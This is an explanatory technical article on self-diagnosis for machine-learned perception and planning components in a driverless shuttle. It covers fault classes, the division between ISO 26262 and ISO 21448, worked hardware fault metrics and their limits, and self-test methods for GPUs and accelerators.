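# Self-diagnosis requirements for machine-learned components in safety-critical vehicles

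## What self-diagnosis means in a vehicle driven partly by learned software

Self-diagnosis means that a road vehicle's own electronics detect, during normal use, conditions that could make the vehicle behave dangerously. For example, a warning lamp lights up when an anti-lock brake sensor fails. Self-diagnosis is harder when part of the driving software is trained on data, because such software can produce a dangerous result even when every part of the vehicle works as built.

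As an example, an automated shuttle with ten seats and no driver runs a fixed loop between a railway station and a hospital at up to 30 km/h, by day, in dry weather or light rain. These roads, weather, light and speeds make up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the automated driving system (ADS) is meant to work. The ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Two parts of the shuttle's software are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data. One, a detector, finds pedestrians in camera images, and the other, a planner, works out a path and a speed for the next few seconds.

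### From the camera to the brakes

In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman divide the work of an ADS into sensing, perception and control. In the shuttle, sensing begins when light passes through a lens and a colour filter onto an image sensor. A signal processor turns the raw readings into a picture thirty times a second. The detector, a neural network, combines the pixel values with millions of stored numbers, called weights, layer after layer. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Further software follows the boxes from picture to picture and estimates where each person is heading. The planner uses that list to produce a trajectory, and a controller converts it into commands for the steering motor and the brakes.

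The list is the planner's only source of information about people. If a pedestrian is missing from it, the shuttle keeps its speed. A pedestrian can be missing for quite different reasons.

### A flipped bit

*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes how cosmic rays and alpha particles can change a single bit in the memory cells that hold a network's weights. The effect depends largely on which bit changes. A common format stores each weight in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Trained weights lie close to zero, so the highest exponent bit is normally 0. If it flips to 1, the weight grows by a factor of 2^128, so a weight of 0.5 becomes roughly 1.7 × 10^38 and overwhelms the contributions of the other weights.

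In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped one random bit for each image in three widely used object detectors and compared the results with a fault-free run. Flips in the network's intermediate values silently changed the number of false or missed objects in 0.4 to 1.8% of cases, and flips in the weights did so in 1.5 to 4.2%. In one street scene, a single flip erased every detection. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, could hide such losses. In one set-up it changed by less than 0.1%, although 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. All these percentages assume that a flip has happened. Engineers can separately estimate how often flips happen, using statistical methods.

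*Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) functional safety standard ISO 26262, defines the terms for this chain of events. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour. In the shuttle, the flipped bit is the fault, the empty list is an error, and the failure is that the shuttle no longer brakes for people.

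This is a random hardware failure. It comes from a physical event or from wear, and nobody can predict when it will occur in a particular shuttle, although engineers can estimate its rate across many parts. Better design does not eliminate it. According to the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020), all electronic systems eventually fail, so engineers are left to detect such faults and possibly prevent them.

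### A programming mistake

Now suppose the memory is sound, but the hand-written routine between the detector and the planner copies the detected people into a table with only 64 rows. Its programmer did not consider that there could be more. The routine works on most days, but when a full train empties at the station, it drops everyone after the 64th person, possibly including someone stepping off the kerb.

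Developers regularly fix bugs in driving software. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected 1,331 bug fixes from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The root causes they list include missing conditional checks, the cause of the problem with the 64 rows, and the symptoms include incorrect handling of obstacles on the road. They counted fixes in code repositories, so the total does not show how often vehicles malfunction in traffic.

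Engineers call this a systematic failure. Another chipmaker's glossary, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, ties it to a deterministic cause that only a change in design, manufacturing or procedure can remove. The same crowd in the same order produces the same omission in every shuttle of the fleet. A second computer running the same code would not help, since both would drop the same person and their outputs would agree. The remedy is mostly in the development process. ISO 26262 requires written safety requirements for the software, verification of each unit and tests of the integrated whole, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises.

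### A scene the training data lacked

The developers trained the shuttle's detector on pictures taken from May to September. On the first freezing morning of the year, a woman in a long padded coat with the hood up crosses in front of the shuttle. The memory is intact, the table has free rows, and the network carries out every multiplication correctly, but its output contains no pedestrian.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same case, a detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes, to illustrate what it calls a semantic shift. In a semantic shift, the object belongs to a category the model covers but has different attributes. No part of the shuttle is faulty. The standard term for its problem is functional insufficiency, a design limit that can cause a hazard without any fault, and the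 coat is the triggering condition.

Unfamiliar scenes cause only some of these misses. Ferreira and colleagues stress that networks also make mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data, and that many unusual inputs are harmless. They add that a network can attach high confidence to a wrong output, so the raw score beside each box is not usable as a warning. The errors that matter for safety are hazardous errors, which are wrong outputs that can lead to harm in the situation at hand. Missing the woman in the coat is a hazardous error, whereas missing a man behind a fence 80 metres away is not.

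The planner can also fail. Even if the woman appears in the list with the correct label, the planner may choose a path that passes too close to her because the drives in its training data included few people who stop halfway across an icy road.

Recent recalls of driverless vehicles in the United States look much like these cases. Zoox told the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, that software on 105 of its robotaxis might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water on faster roads but not stop, with an estimated defect rate of 100%, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The official filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), lists the component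 as the driving system itself, as it stood before operational changes on April 20. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) concerns a planning problem in a system from the company Avride, which may carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". These descriptions fit functional insufficiencies, though a programming mistake could produce the same symptoms. Either way, Waymo's estimated defect rate of 100% is consistent with a design flaw shared by every vehicle, rather than a random fault in a single vehicle, such as one caused by a cosmic ray.

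### Which standard covers which failure

ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, including those in software. The case of the woman in the coat falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its overview of hazards assigns faults in electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448, with a separate line for insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

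ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the intended function itself, so it calls for other measures. The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that a functional insufficiency can also be read as a systematic fault. Like a systematic fault, it arises in development and is present in every vehicle, and a second copy of the network would fail to detect the same woman.

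The shuttle example suggests why the distinction has some merit. A reviewer can point to the line of code that allows only 64 people and to the requirement it violates, but nobody can point to the faulty weight. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) note in *Connected Dependability Cage* that developers can state a goal such as classifying objects but have no accepted way to translate it into pixel-level requirements, because people vary so much in posture and appearance. The shuttle's developers can add winter pictures and retrain, but doing so cannot show that coats were the only gap.

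*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes this division because keeping the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent takes extra work. More seriously, it objects that ISO 21448 calls for developers of highly automated vehicles to break down a numerical risk limit for the whole vehicle into verifiable performance for each component, but is vague about how to do so. For the shuttle, developers would have to use a tolerable collision rate to work out how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

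*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts disturbances of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) by origin. Hardware, calibration and software faults match the definition in ISO 26262, while weather and other outside interference belong to ISO 21448. The paper has a further category for combinations. For example, a scratched lens and a low sun might each be tolerable alone but together hide a pedestrian. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends both standards for components that use artificial intelligence, and ISO lists the two older standards as due for revision.

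### Detecting, deciding and responding

Self-diagnosis has to detect that something is wrong, determine whether and how the shuttle can still drive, and trigger a response before anyone is harmed. In ISO 26262, a technical measure that detects or controls faults in this way is called a safety mechanism. For learned components, the usual term is monitor, meaning a component that checks during operation whether the learned component's input, internal state or output is trustworthy.

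How strict these requirements are depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A (lowest) to D (highest). Developers derive it from the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to situations where it can arise, and controllability, meaning the chance that the people involved can still avert it. The shuttle has no driver who can brake and is around pedestrians all day, so the goal of not hitting them would very probably get a D.

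The right response depends on the problem. If the memory has already corrected a flipped bit, the shuttle can drive on. If one of several cameras fails, it might continue at walking pace, which ISO 26262 calls degradation. Aslam and colleagues propose a graded scheme for perception. Several trained models run side by side, and the system ignores the output of any model that deviates too far from the others. If a second monitor finds an object unlike the training data, the system switches to a rule-based method that uses lidar data. The last resort is a manoeuvre such as an emergency stop.

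Such a manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Yatbaz and colleagues distinguish vehicles that can hand control back to a human after an alert from more highly automated ones that must reach safety on their own, as the shuttle must. The shuttle may need to keep driving before it stops. If the alarm comes on a level crossing, for example, it should clear the rails first. ISO 26262 calls this interim driving emergency operation.

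### When the checks run

A start-up test runs before the shuttle leaves the depot, so it can find a memory cell that failed overnight but not a bit that flips later. Periodic tests repeat during the drive. ISO defines the diagnostic test time interval as the time from one test run to the next, including the run itself. It notes that detection can take longer than this interval because some designs must detect a fault several times before they raise an alarm. Continuous monitoring runs alongside every computation. In a lockstep processor, for example, two cores perform the same work and a circuit compares their outputs every cycle.

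The choice depends on the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the hazard it causes if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and a bit flips when a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead. With standing passengers it brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 8.7 metres to stop. It must therefore start braking within 6.3 metres, or about three quarters of a second, to avoid a collision. A test that runs once a second may run too late. It may also miss the fault, since some transient faults last only a few clock cycles.

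Start-up and periodic tests cannot catch the detector's failure on the woman in the coat. Engineers could store a hundred reference pictures in the shuttle and feed them to the detector every second, and it would pass each time because it has not changed since it left the factory. The failure occurs only when the network processes that particular scene, so a monitor has to catch it while the scene is in front of the camera, without knowing the right answer.

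Engineers measure how well random hardware failures are detected with diagnostic coverage, the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. ISO 26262 ties target values for hardware to the ASIL. Can engineers measure the detection of functional insufficiencies in the same way, by stating what share of the detector's hazardous errors its monitor will catch in time?

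## How functional safety standards score hardware diagnosis

Engineers already have an established way to state what share of dangerous hardware faults a diagnostic mechanism detects. ISO 26262 devotes two clauses of its hardware part to numerical evaluation, and the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), contrasts this with the software phases, which have no equivalent. The share detected, called diagnostic coverage, is only one input to the calculation. A mechanism that detects 99% of a chip's dangerous faults can itself break, and if the chip's failure rate is high, the undetected 1% may still be too much. The standard therefore combines coverage with failure rates to calculate two ratios and one absolute rate.

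The current edition dates from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on a draft successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026, so the targets could change.

### Six classes of fault

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (*In Compliance Magazine*, 2016) analyses an electric steering system in which a chip switches current through the steering motor. If the chip lets too much current through, the motor can turn the wheels on its own. That would violate a safety goal, the standard's term for a top-level safety requirement. The article estimates the rate of this fault at 28 FIT ("failures in time"), or 28 failures per billion hours of operation.

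Without any safety mechanism, all 28 FIT would be single-point faults, since one fault is enough to violate the goal. But the steering system has software that checks whether the measured current is plausible and, if it is far too high, cuts the power by opening a relay. The article gives this safety mechanism a coverage of 90%. The other 10%, or 2.8 FIT, are residual faults. On the road, a residual fault is just as dangerous as a single-point fault. The different name only indicates that the chip has a safety mechanism that doesn't catch the fault.

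The relay can fail too. If its contacts stick together, the vehicle still steers normally, and the defect matters only if the motor chip also fails. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* calls this a dual-point fault, which leads to a failure in combination with another, independent fault. A dual-point fault is "detected" if a safety mechanism finds it, such as a test that switches the relay on and off at every start. It is "perceived" if the driver notices it. If neither happens within a set time, it is "latent" and can remain in the vehicle for years.

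Safe faults, the last class, do not noticeably raise the chance of violating the safety goal. One example is a bit stuck in memory that the program never reads.

Texas Instruments leaves perceived faults out of its chip-level analysis because a chipmaker cannot account for the driver's attention. The shuttle has no driver, so a fault that causes a slight shudder in the steering, which a driver would feel, is latent unless a mechanism detects it.

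### Sorting the failure rates

Engineers use a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) to assign failure rates to these classes. *AURIX™ MCU*, a note from the chipmaker Infineon on its microcontrollers, describes FMEDA as a quantitative, bottom-up analysis that applies only to hardware. In practice it is often a complex spreadsheet, according to Battikha's *Is Engineering Best Judgement really “Best”?*, a blog post from the chip-design software company Siemens EDA. *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics* (Armato, Kehl and Fischer, 2026) describes how engineers divide a chip into parts, subparts and finally failure modes. A failure mode is a way a component can go wrong, such as an arithmetic unit delivering a wrong sum.

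Engineers need a rate for each failure mode. They take a base failure rate for the part, often from a handbook of historical component data, and estimate what fraction of it belongs to each mode. In the Texas Instruments spreadsheet, the base rate depends on the environmental conditions the customer enters, and there are separate totals for permanent faults, transient faults and faults in the chip's package.

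Engineers then divide each failure rate among fault classes, and the guideline part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) contains a flow diagram for this. They first set aside the safe faults. If the remaining faults could violate the safety goal on their own and the hardware part has no safety mechanism, they are all single-point faults. If there is a mechanism, the faults it misses are residual and the faults it covers are counted as dual-point. Faults that can violate the goal only in combination with another fault are also dual-point. Dual-point faults that no mechanism detects and no driver perceives are latent.

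A failure mode can therefore need two coverage figures, one for preventing harm and one for revealing the fault. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* (Grosse, Hampton and colleagues) lists both for a small memory buffer with an error-correcting code, which is a set of extra bits that lets a circuit repair a flipped one. For the memory cells, it gives coverage of 99.9% for residual faults and 90% for latent ones. A memory that repairs an error without reporting it prevents harm for now, but nobody knows that the cell is defective.

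### The metrics and their targets

Köhler and Bertsche, in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses*, relate diagnostic coverage (DC) to the dangerous failure rate only. With λ for a failure rate, DD for "dangerous detected" and DU for "dangerous undetected":

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) extends this to all the safety-related hardware. It is the share of the total failure rate that is neither single-point (SPF) nor residual (RF):

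SPFM = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ_total

Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* explains it as the percentage of potential single defects that the design can tolerate, weighted by their likelihood. The latent-fault metric (LFM) takes the failure rate that remains after removing the single-point and residual faults, and gives the share of it that is not latent:

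LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

Because both metrics are ratios, they do not show how often something goes wrong. A design can reach 99% with a total rate of 100 FIT or of 100,000 FIT. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) fills this gap. It is the probability that random hardware failures violate the safety goal at some point in the operating lifetime T, divided by T:

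PMHF = P(violation within T) / T

When failure rates are low and the mechanism works continuously, Köhler and Bertsche reduce this to approximately the residual failure rate, (1 − DC) × λ. Dual-point faults usually add little. In Compliance Magazine's steering analysis attributes 99.98% of the motor chip's contribution to residual faults and 0.02% to dual-point faults.

The targets depend on the ASIL:

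| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no target | no target |
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT (recommended) |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

The captions that Infineon reproduces from the standard call these values a "possible source" for a project's targets, which implies that developers may derive the targets another way. Developers may also replace the PMHF with a separate evaluation of each cause of a safety goal violation.

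In Compliance Magazine takes 9,500 operating hours as a typical useful life for a car. At 10 FIT, random hardware failures would cause roughly one vehicle in 10,500 to violate the safety goal during that time.

### A processor with 500 FIT

Suppose the processor running the shuttle's pedestrian detector has a failure rate of 500 FIT. Of this, 100 FIT are safe and 400 are dangerous, meaning they could cause the shuttle to hit a pedestrian. A safety mechanism covers 99% of the dangerous failures. The mechanism has a failure rate of 50 FIT, and a self-test finds 90% of its faults.

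The total safety-related rate is 500 + 50 = 550 FIT. The mechanism misses 1% of the 400 dangerous FIT, which leaves 4 FIT residual:

SPFM = 1 − 4/550 = 99.27%

The self-test misses 10% of the mechanism's 50 FIT, which leaves 5 FIT latent:

LFM = 1 − 5/(550 − 4) = 1 − 5/546 = 99.08%

The 4 FIT of residual faults count in full toward the PMHF. Pairs of faults also contribute, when the mechanism has already failed unnoticed and the processor then develops a fault that the mechanism would have caught. Such processor faults occur at a rate of 396 FIT. By the method in *In Compliance Magazine*, the probability that the mechanism has a latent fault by the end of 9,500 hours is 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500, or about 0.005%. Multiplying this by 396 FIT gives about 0.02 FIT. Faults that arise in the mechanism between two self-tests add far less if the test runs every hour. The PMHF is therefore about 4.02 FIT.

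All three results meet the ASIL D targets, but by very different margins. The single-point fault metric passes by about a quarter of a percentage point and would fail if the mechanism's coverage fell below 98.6%. With 90% coverage, the residual rate would be 40 FIT and the metric would be 92.7%, enough only for ASIL B. The latent-fault metric would still be 90.8% even if the mechanism had no self-test, because the denominator includes the processor's failure rate, which is much larger than the mechanism's.

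Grosse and colleagues saw a similar effect with their memory buffer. When they enlarged it from 16 entries to 1,024 without improving its protection, the single-point fault metric rose from 90.60% to 97.17%, from the ASIL B range to the ASIL C range. The metric rose because well-protected memory cells now made up most of the total, even though the number of possible faults in the unprotected control logic grew from 658 to 17,466. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the absolute failure rate is also low.

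The PMHF target of 10 FIT is a combined limit for all hardware whose failure could violate the safety goal. The processor accounts for 4 FIT, which leaves 6 FIT for the cameras, wiring, power supply and brakes.

### What the example simplifies

The calculation treats faults in the mechanism as harmless until the processor fails too. Grosse and colleagues point out that this is true only of the mechanism's passive part, which produces diagnostic signals. A fault in its active part, such as a circuit that corrects data on their way to the processor, can corrupt those data even when the processor is working. If 10 of the mechanism's 50 FIT came from unprotected active logic, the residual rate would rise to 14 FIT and the single-point fault metric would fall to 97.5%, which is too low for ASIL D.

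The example also assumes that the mechanism reports every fault it covers. If it silently corrected a tenth of the 396 FIT, another 39.6 FIT would be latent and the latent-fault metric would drop to 91.8%. The self-test does matter in that case, because without it the metric would be 83.6%, below the ASIL D target.

A real analysis would have many failure modes, each with its own rate and coverage, and would treat permanent and transient faults separately. The example also assumes that the mechanism acts quickly enough. According to Köhler and Bertsche, ISO 26262 gives a mechanism no credit if handling the fault takes longer than the fault-tolerant time interval. The 9,500-hour lifetime is another convenient assumption. A shuttle that runs twelve hours a day reaches it in little more than two years, and latent faults have more time to accumulate over a longer life. In this example, a longer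 lifetime would change the PMHF only slightly, because residual faults dominate it.

### The parent standard, IEC 61508

ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics used in many industries. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest), which reflect how much a safety function must reduce a risk. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once in five years. The operator tolerates this only once in 10,000 years, so the risk must fall by a factor of 2,000. If a single safety function has to achieve this, it must fail less than once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it, which corresponds to SIL 3.

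The counterpart of the single-point fault metric is the safe failure fraction (SFF). With λ_S for the rate of safe failures:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

For the example processor, this is (100 + 396)/500 = 99.2%. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* notes that the two ratios are similar, except that the single-point fault metric also counts multiple-point faults as favourable. That may be why ISO 26262 needs a separate metric for latent faults.

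The two standards also differ on which failures count as safe. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, only failures that force the system into a safe state, for example by causing an unnecessary shutdown, count as safe in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. If the processor's 100 FIT of safe failures have no effect, engineers must leave them out, and the safe failure fraction is then 396/400, or exactly 99%.

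IEC 61508 combines this fraction with hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can tolerate before it fails. A single processor has a tolerance of 0. Three channels that decide by majority have a tolerance of 1, because two healthy channels can outvote a faulty one. The standard also distinguishes simple devices with well-known failure behaviour (type A) from complex ones (type B), which usually include processors. For type B, Lundteigen lists the highest level that each combination permits:

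| Hardware fault tolerance | SFF below 60% | SFF 60–90% | SFF 90–99% | SFF above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A single processor would be eligible for SIL 3 at 99.2% and on the border with SIL 2 at exactly 99%. The safety function as a whole must also stay below a limit on its probability or frequency of dangerous failure. This limit serves much the same purpose as the PMHF.

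Where a standard prescribes fault tolerance, engineers still have to calculate the failure probability. Lundteigen explains that the industry wanted to limit how far it trusts this calculation, since optimistic failure rates can make an overly simple design look adequate. ISO 26262 has no table of required fault tolerance, so a single channel can reach ASIL D if its metrics are good enough.

Since 2010, IEC 61508 has offered an alternative that does not use the safe failure fraction. Manufacturers who choose it need extensive field failure data and must include its uncertainty in the calculation. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take a thousand devices 3.4 years to accumulate. A hardware or software upgrade during that time can invalidate the data. A draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable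 electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds requirements for diagnostic functions and for common-cause failures, in which several channels fail from the same cause.

### Where coverage figures come from

The quickest source of a coverage figure is a table in an annex to the hardware part of ISO 26262. As the Chinese-language guide *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)* summarises, the table lists common diagnostic techniques and grades the coverage they can typically achieve as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). The 90% for the steering system's current check comes from this annex. These figures are round numbers for types of mechanism, not measurements of a particular chip. Moving from high to medium coverage multiplies the undetected failure rate by ten.

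Choosing the grade takes judgement. Battikha describes a block of registers with a parity bit, which reveals any single flipped bit but can miss multiple flips. One engineer could treat the block as memory and cite the standard to justify a grade of 60%, while another could argue for 90% because parity works well against single-bit faults. The first engineer would record an undetected failure rate four times as high for the same circuit. A similar problem exists outside the car industry. *A Novel Approach to Estimating Proof Test Coverage for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for these valves in industrial plants, published estimates of how many faults a test finds agree only moderately and rest mostly on opinion.

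Fault injection provides better evidence. Engineers simulate the chip running a program, introduce a fault, and observe whether the chip's output changes and whether the safety mechanism responds. If the output stays correct, the fault is safe. Otherwise it is dangerous, and it counts as detected if the safety mechanism responds. Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that are detected, weighted by fault rate if the rates differ.

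Replacing estimates with fault analysis can change the result considerably. Grosse and colleagues began with cautious estimates for their memory buffer and obtained a single-point fault metric of 85.35%, too low for ASIL B. They then used automated fault analysis, which did not require a test program. They found that only about half of the possible faults in the main decoding logic could violate the safety goal and that the existing mechanism caught 37.4% of those. The metric rose to 90.60%, although the encoder's coverage was 97%, lower than the estimated 99.9%.

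Testing every possible fault in a large automotive chip is prohibitively expensive, as *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes, so engineers inject a random sample. Armato and colleagues give the usual formula for its size, n, where N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, p the expected proportion and t a constant for the confidence level:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

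With a million possible faults, about 9,500 injections are enough to estimate a proportion to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. This assumes the least favourable case, p = 0.5. If the true proportion is close to 99%, the same sample gives a margin of about 0.2 points.

Sampling error is therefore manageable. The program that the simulated chip runs is a bigger worry, because a fault in a circuit that the program hardly uses will look safe, whatever it might do in traffic. Armato and colleagues warn that an unsuitable program can give misleading results in all the categories. They also object that analysts usually enter coverage and failure rates as exact values, which makes the resulting metrics look more precise than they are. They propose calculating the standard deviation of the single-point fault metric from the uncertainty (σ) of its inputs. For a single failure mode, their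 formula becomes:

σ_SPFM ≈ √(λ² × σ_DC² + (1 − DC)² × σ_λ²) / λ_total

Suppose the example processor's coverage is uncertain by half a percentage point and its dangerous failure rate by 20%, or 80 FIT. The two terms under the root are (400 × 0.005)² = 4 and (0.01 × 80)² = 0.64, and the standard deviation is about 0.39 percentage points. The true single-point fault metric could easily be 98.9% rather than 99.27%, which would miss the ASIL D target. Most of the uncertainty comes from the coverage, even though the failure rate is far less certain in relative terms.

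The metrics are probably most useful for comparing designs and finding unprotected parts. They are less convincing as proof that a design meets a threshold, particularly if the margin is a few tenths of a point and the coverage comes from a table. *In Compliance Magazine* similarly calls the fault trees behind a PMHF a structured record of the analyst's best understanding, not a proof of safety.

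### What the calculation takes for granted

All these metrics require a list of failure modes. For a memory cell, the list is short and well established, because a cell can stick at 0, stick at 1 or flip. The list is longer and more subjective for a complex chip, but engineers can still work through the circuit diagram part by part. A failure mode missing from the list contributes nothing to the residual rate, so an incomplete list makes the metrics look better.

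Each failure mode also needs a known rate. Köhler and Bertsche state the usual assumption that the rate is constant throughout the operating life, so a chip is as likely to fail in its ninth year as in its second. The handbook values behind these rates vary widely, but a rate exists in principle, which is not true of programming mistakes.

The calculation of dual-point faults also assumes that the two faults are independent. *In Compliance Magazine* cites evidence that analysts tend to see independence where an objective observer would find a correlation. If the processor and its mechanism share a power supply, one voltage surge could disable both, and the 0.02 FIT in the example would be far too low.

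Finally, the faults must arise independently of the driving scene. A cosmic ray is no more likely to hit the shuttle's memory when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The scene can still determine whether a fault does harm. Köhler and Bertsche mention a weakened battery that causes no trouble until a sudden evasive manoeuvre coincides with a high electrical load. But each failure mode has one rate and one coverage figure, and neither depends on what is in front of the camera. Engineers can therefore determine coverage in a simulation and apply it on every street. They could not do this for a pedestrian detector whose errors come from the scene.

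## Self-tests for the processors that run neural networks

A hardware coverage figure is valid wherever the vehicle drives, but only for the parts of the chip that a safety mechanism covers. The shuttle's detector runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or a specialised accelerator, which divides the multiplications among hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units. The weights are stored in memory, and a conventional processor starts each computation and collects the result. No single mechanism can practically cover all these parts, so engineers combine several.

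### Tests at start-up and shutdown

In logic built-in self-test, circuitry on the chip generates random patterns and applies them to scan chains, as Electronic Design's *Automation boosts analog and digital test of automotive ICs* describes. Scan chains connect the chip's one-bit storage cells (flip-flops) in long rows so that a test can set and read them. The test mainly targets stuck-at faults, in which a wire stays at 0 or 1 whatever the logic does. The patterns overwrite the chip's working state, so the chip cannot drive the shuttle during the test.

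NVIDIA's *IST* documents such a test for the company's driving computers. When someone switches the vehicle on, a separate microcontroller triggers the test, and a test controller takes over the entire chip. After a restart, software passes the results to the microcontroller, where the vehicle maker's application determines the response. NVIDIA reports coverage of over 90%, for ASIL B. On Infineon's microcontrollers, the key-on test involves only safety-relevant flip-flops, about 8 to 10% of the total, and the key-off test covers all the logic. Semiconductor Engineering's *In-System/In-Field Testing Using High-Quality Deterministic Test Patterns* warns that high test quality is hard to reach with random patterns on complex designs, and that masking unknown values takes up chip area and reduces speed.

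Memory built-in self-test writes known values into memory cells and reads them back. At power-on, the test can erase the memory's contents. While the vehicle drives, it can run in short bursts when the memory is free. According to Electronic Design, these bursts barely affect performance.

### Protection during the drive

Error-correcting memory checks data on every read. The usual code corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. Hassan and Rehman (2026) report in *UniCASE* that conventional modules need 12.5% more memory capacity for this, and that decoding takes several to tens of clock cycles in recent schemes. They also cite a rate of about 1,095 errors per million cells per billion hours for an older type of on-chip memory. If the shuttle's detector kept ten million 8-bit weights in such memory, flips would occur at 87,600 FIT, or about once every 11,400 hours. Without protection,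 the detector would stay below 10 FIT only if fewer than one flip in 8,760 were dangerous. Qutub and colleagues' weight flips changed detections far more often than that, so leaving the weights unprotected is hard to justify.

Reporting corrected errors can also help detect faults in the error-correcting circuit itself. Grosse and colleagues analysed a decoder that corrected single-bit errors but reported only double-bit errors. When they also connected its single-error signal, coverage of latent faults in the decoder's active logic rose from 15.7% to 47.7%.

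Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, points out that error-correcting memory does not help if a multiplier computes a wrong product from correct inputs. Lockstep catches such errors, whether the fault is permanent or transient, but it requires a second core. That is practical for the small processor that supervises the computation, but much less so for a whole GPU. Running the same computation twice in software also adds a large overhead, which *FT-Transformer* (2025) measured at 62.5% on a transformer, a common type of large network.

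A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reset or an alarm unless the software restarts it in time. It costs very little and detects a processor that has hung. It does not detect wrong output that arrives on time, such as an empty list of pedestrians when there are people in the road.

### Test programs and test images

Software test libraries fill part of the gap between start-up tests and lockstep. They are short programs that feed chosen values to a hardware unit, carry the effect of any fault to memory and compare the result with a stored one. They need no extra hardware, run at normal speed and fit into idle moments. *Using STLs for Effective In-field Test of GPUs* (Rodriguez Condia, Augusto da Silva and colleagues, 2023) describes such a library for an open-source GPU model. It detected 92.6% of the stuck-at faults in a core's logic, enough for ASIL B. The model resembles an old NVIDIA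 design and lacks caches, and the figure excludes main memory and its controllers.

Current GPUs do much of their neural-network arithmetic in tensor cores, units built to multiply matrices. Limas Sierra, Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues (2025) note in *A Structured Method to Generate Self-Test Libraries for Tensor Cores* that the protection for memory and control logic does not cover these units. An earlier self-test library covered 92% of the stuck-at faults in tensor cores, but its developers needed the chip's internal plans. Limas Sierra and colleagues instead put test values into ordinary matrix multiplications, which a vehicle maker can run without those plans.

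Test libraries still interrupt the network, whereas known-answer tests use the network itself as the test program. Between two live frames, the software runs a stored image through the network and compares the output with that of a fault-free run. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues built such images for a small GPU with 128 cores in *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs* (2023). They used a test-pattern tool to find input values that, combined with the actual weights of the network's first layer, would expose stuck-at faults in a multiplier. They then placed these values at the pixels that each multiplier would process.

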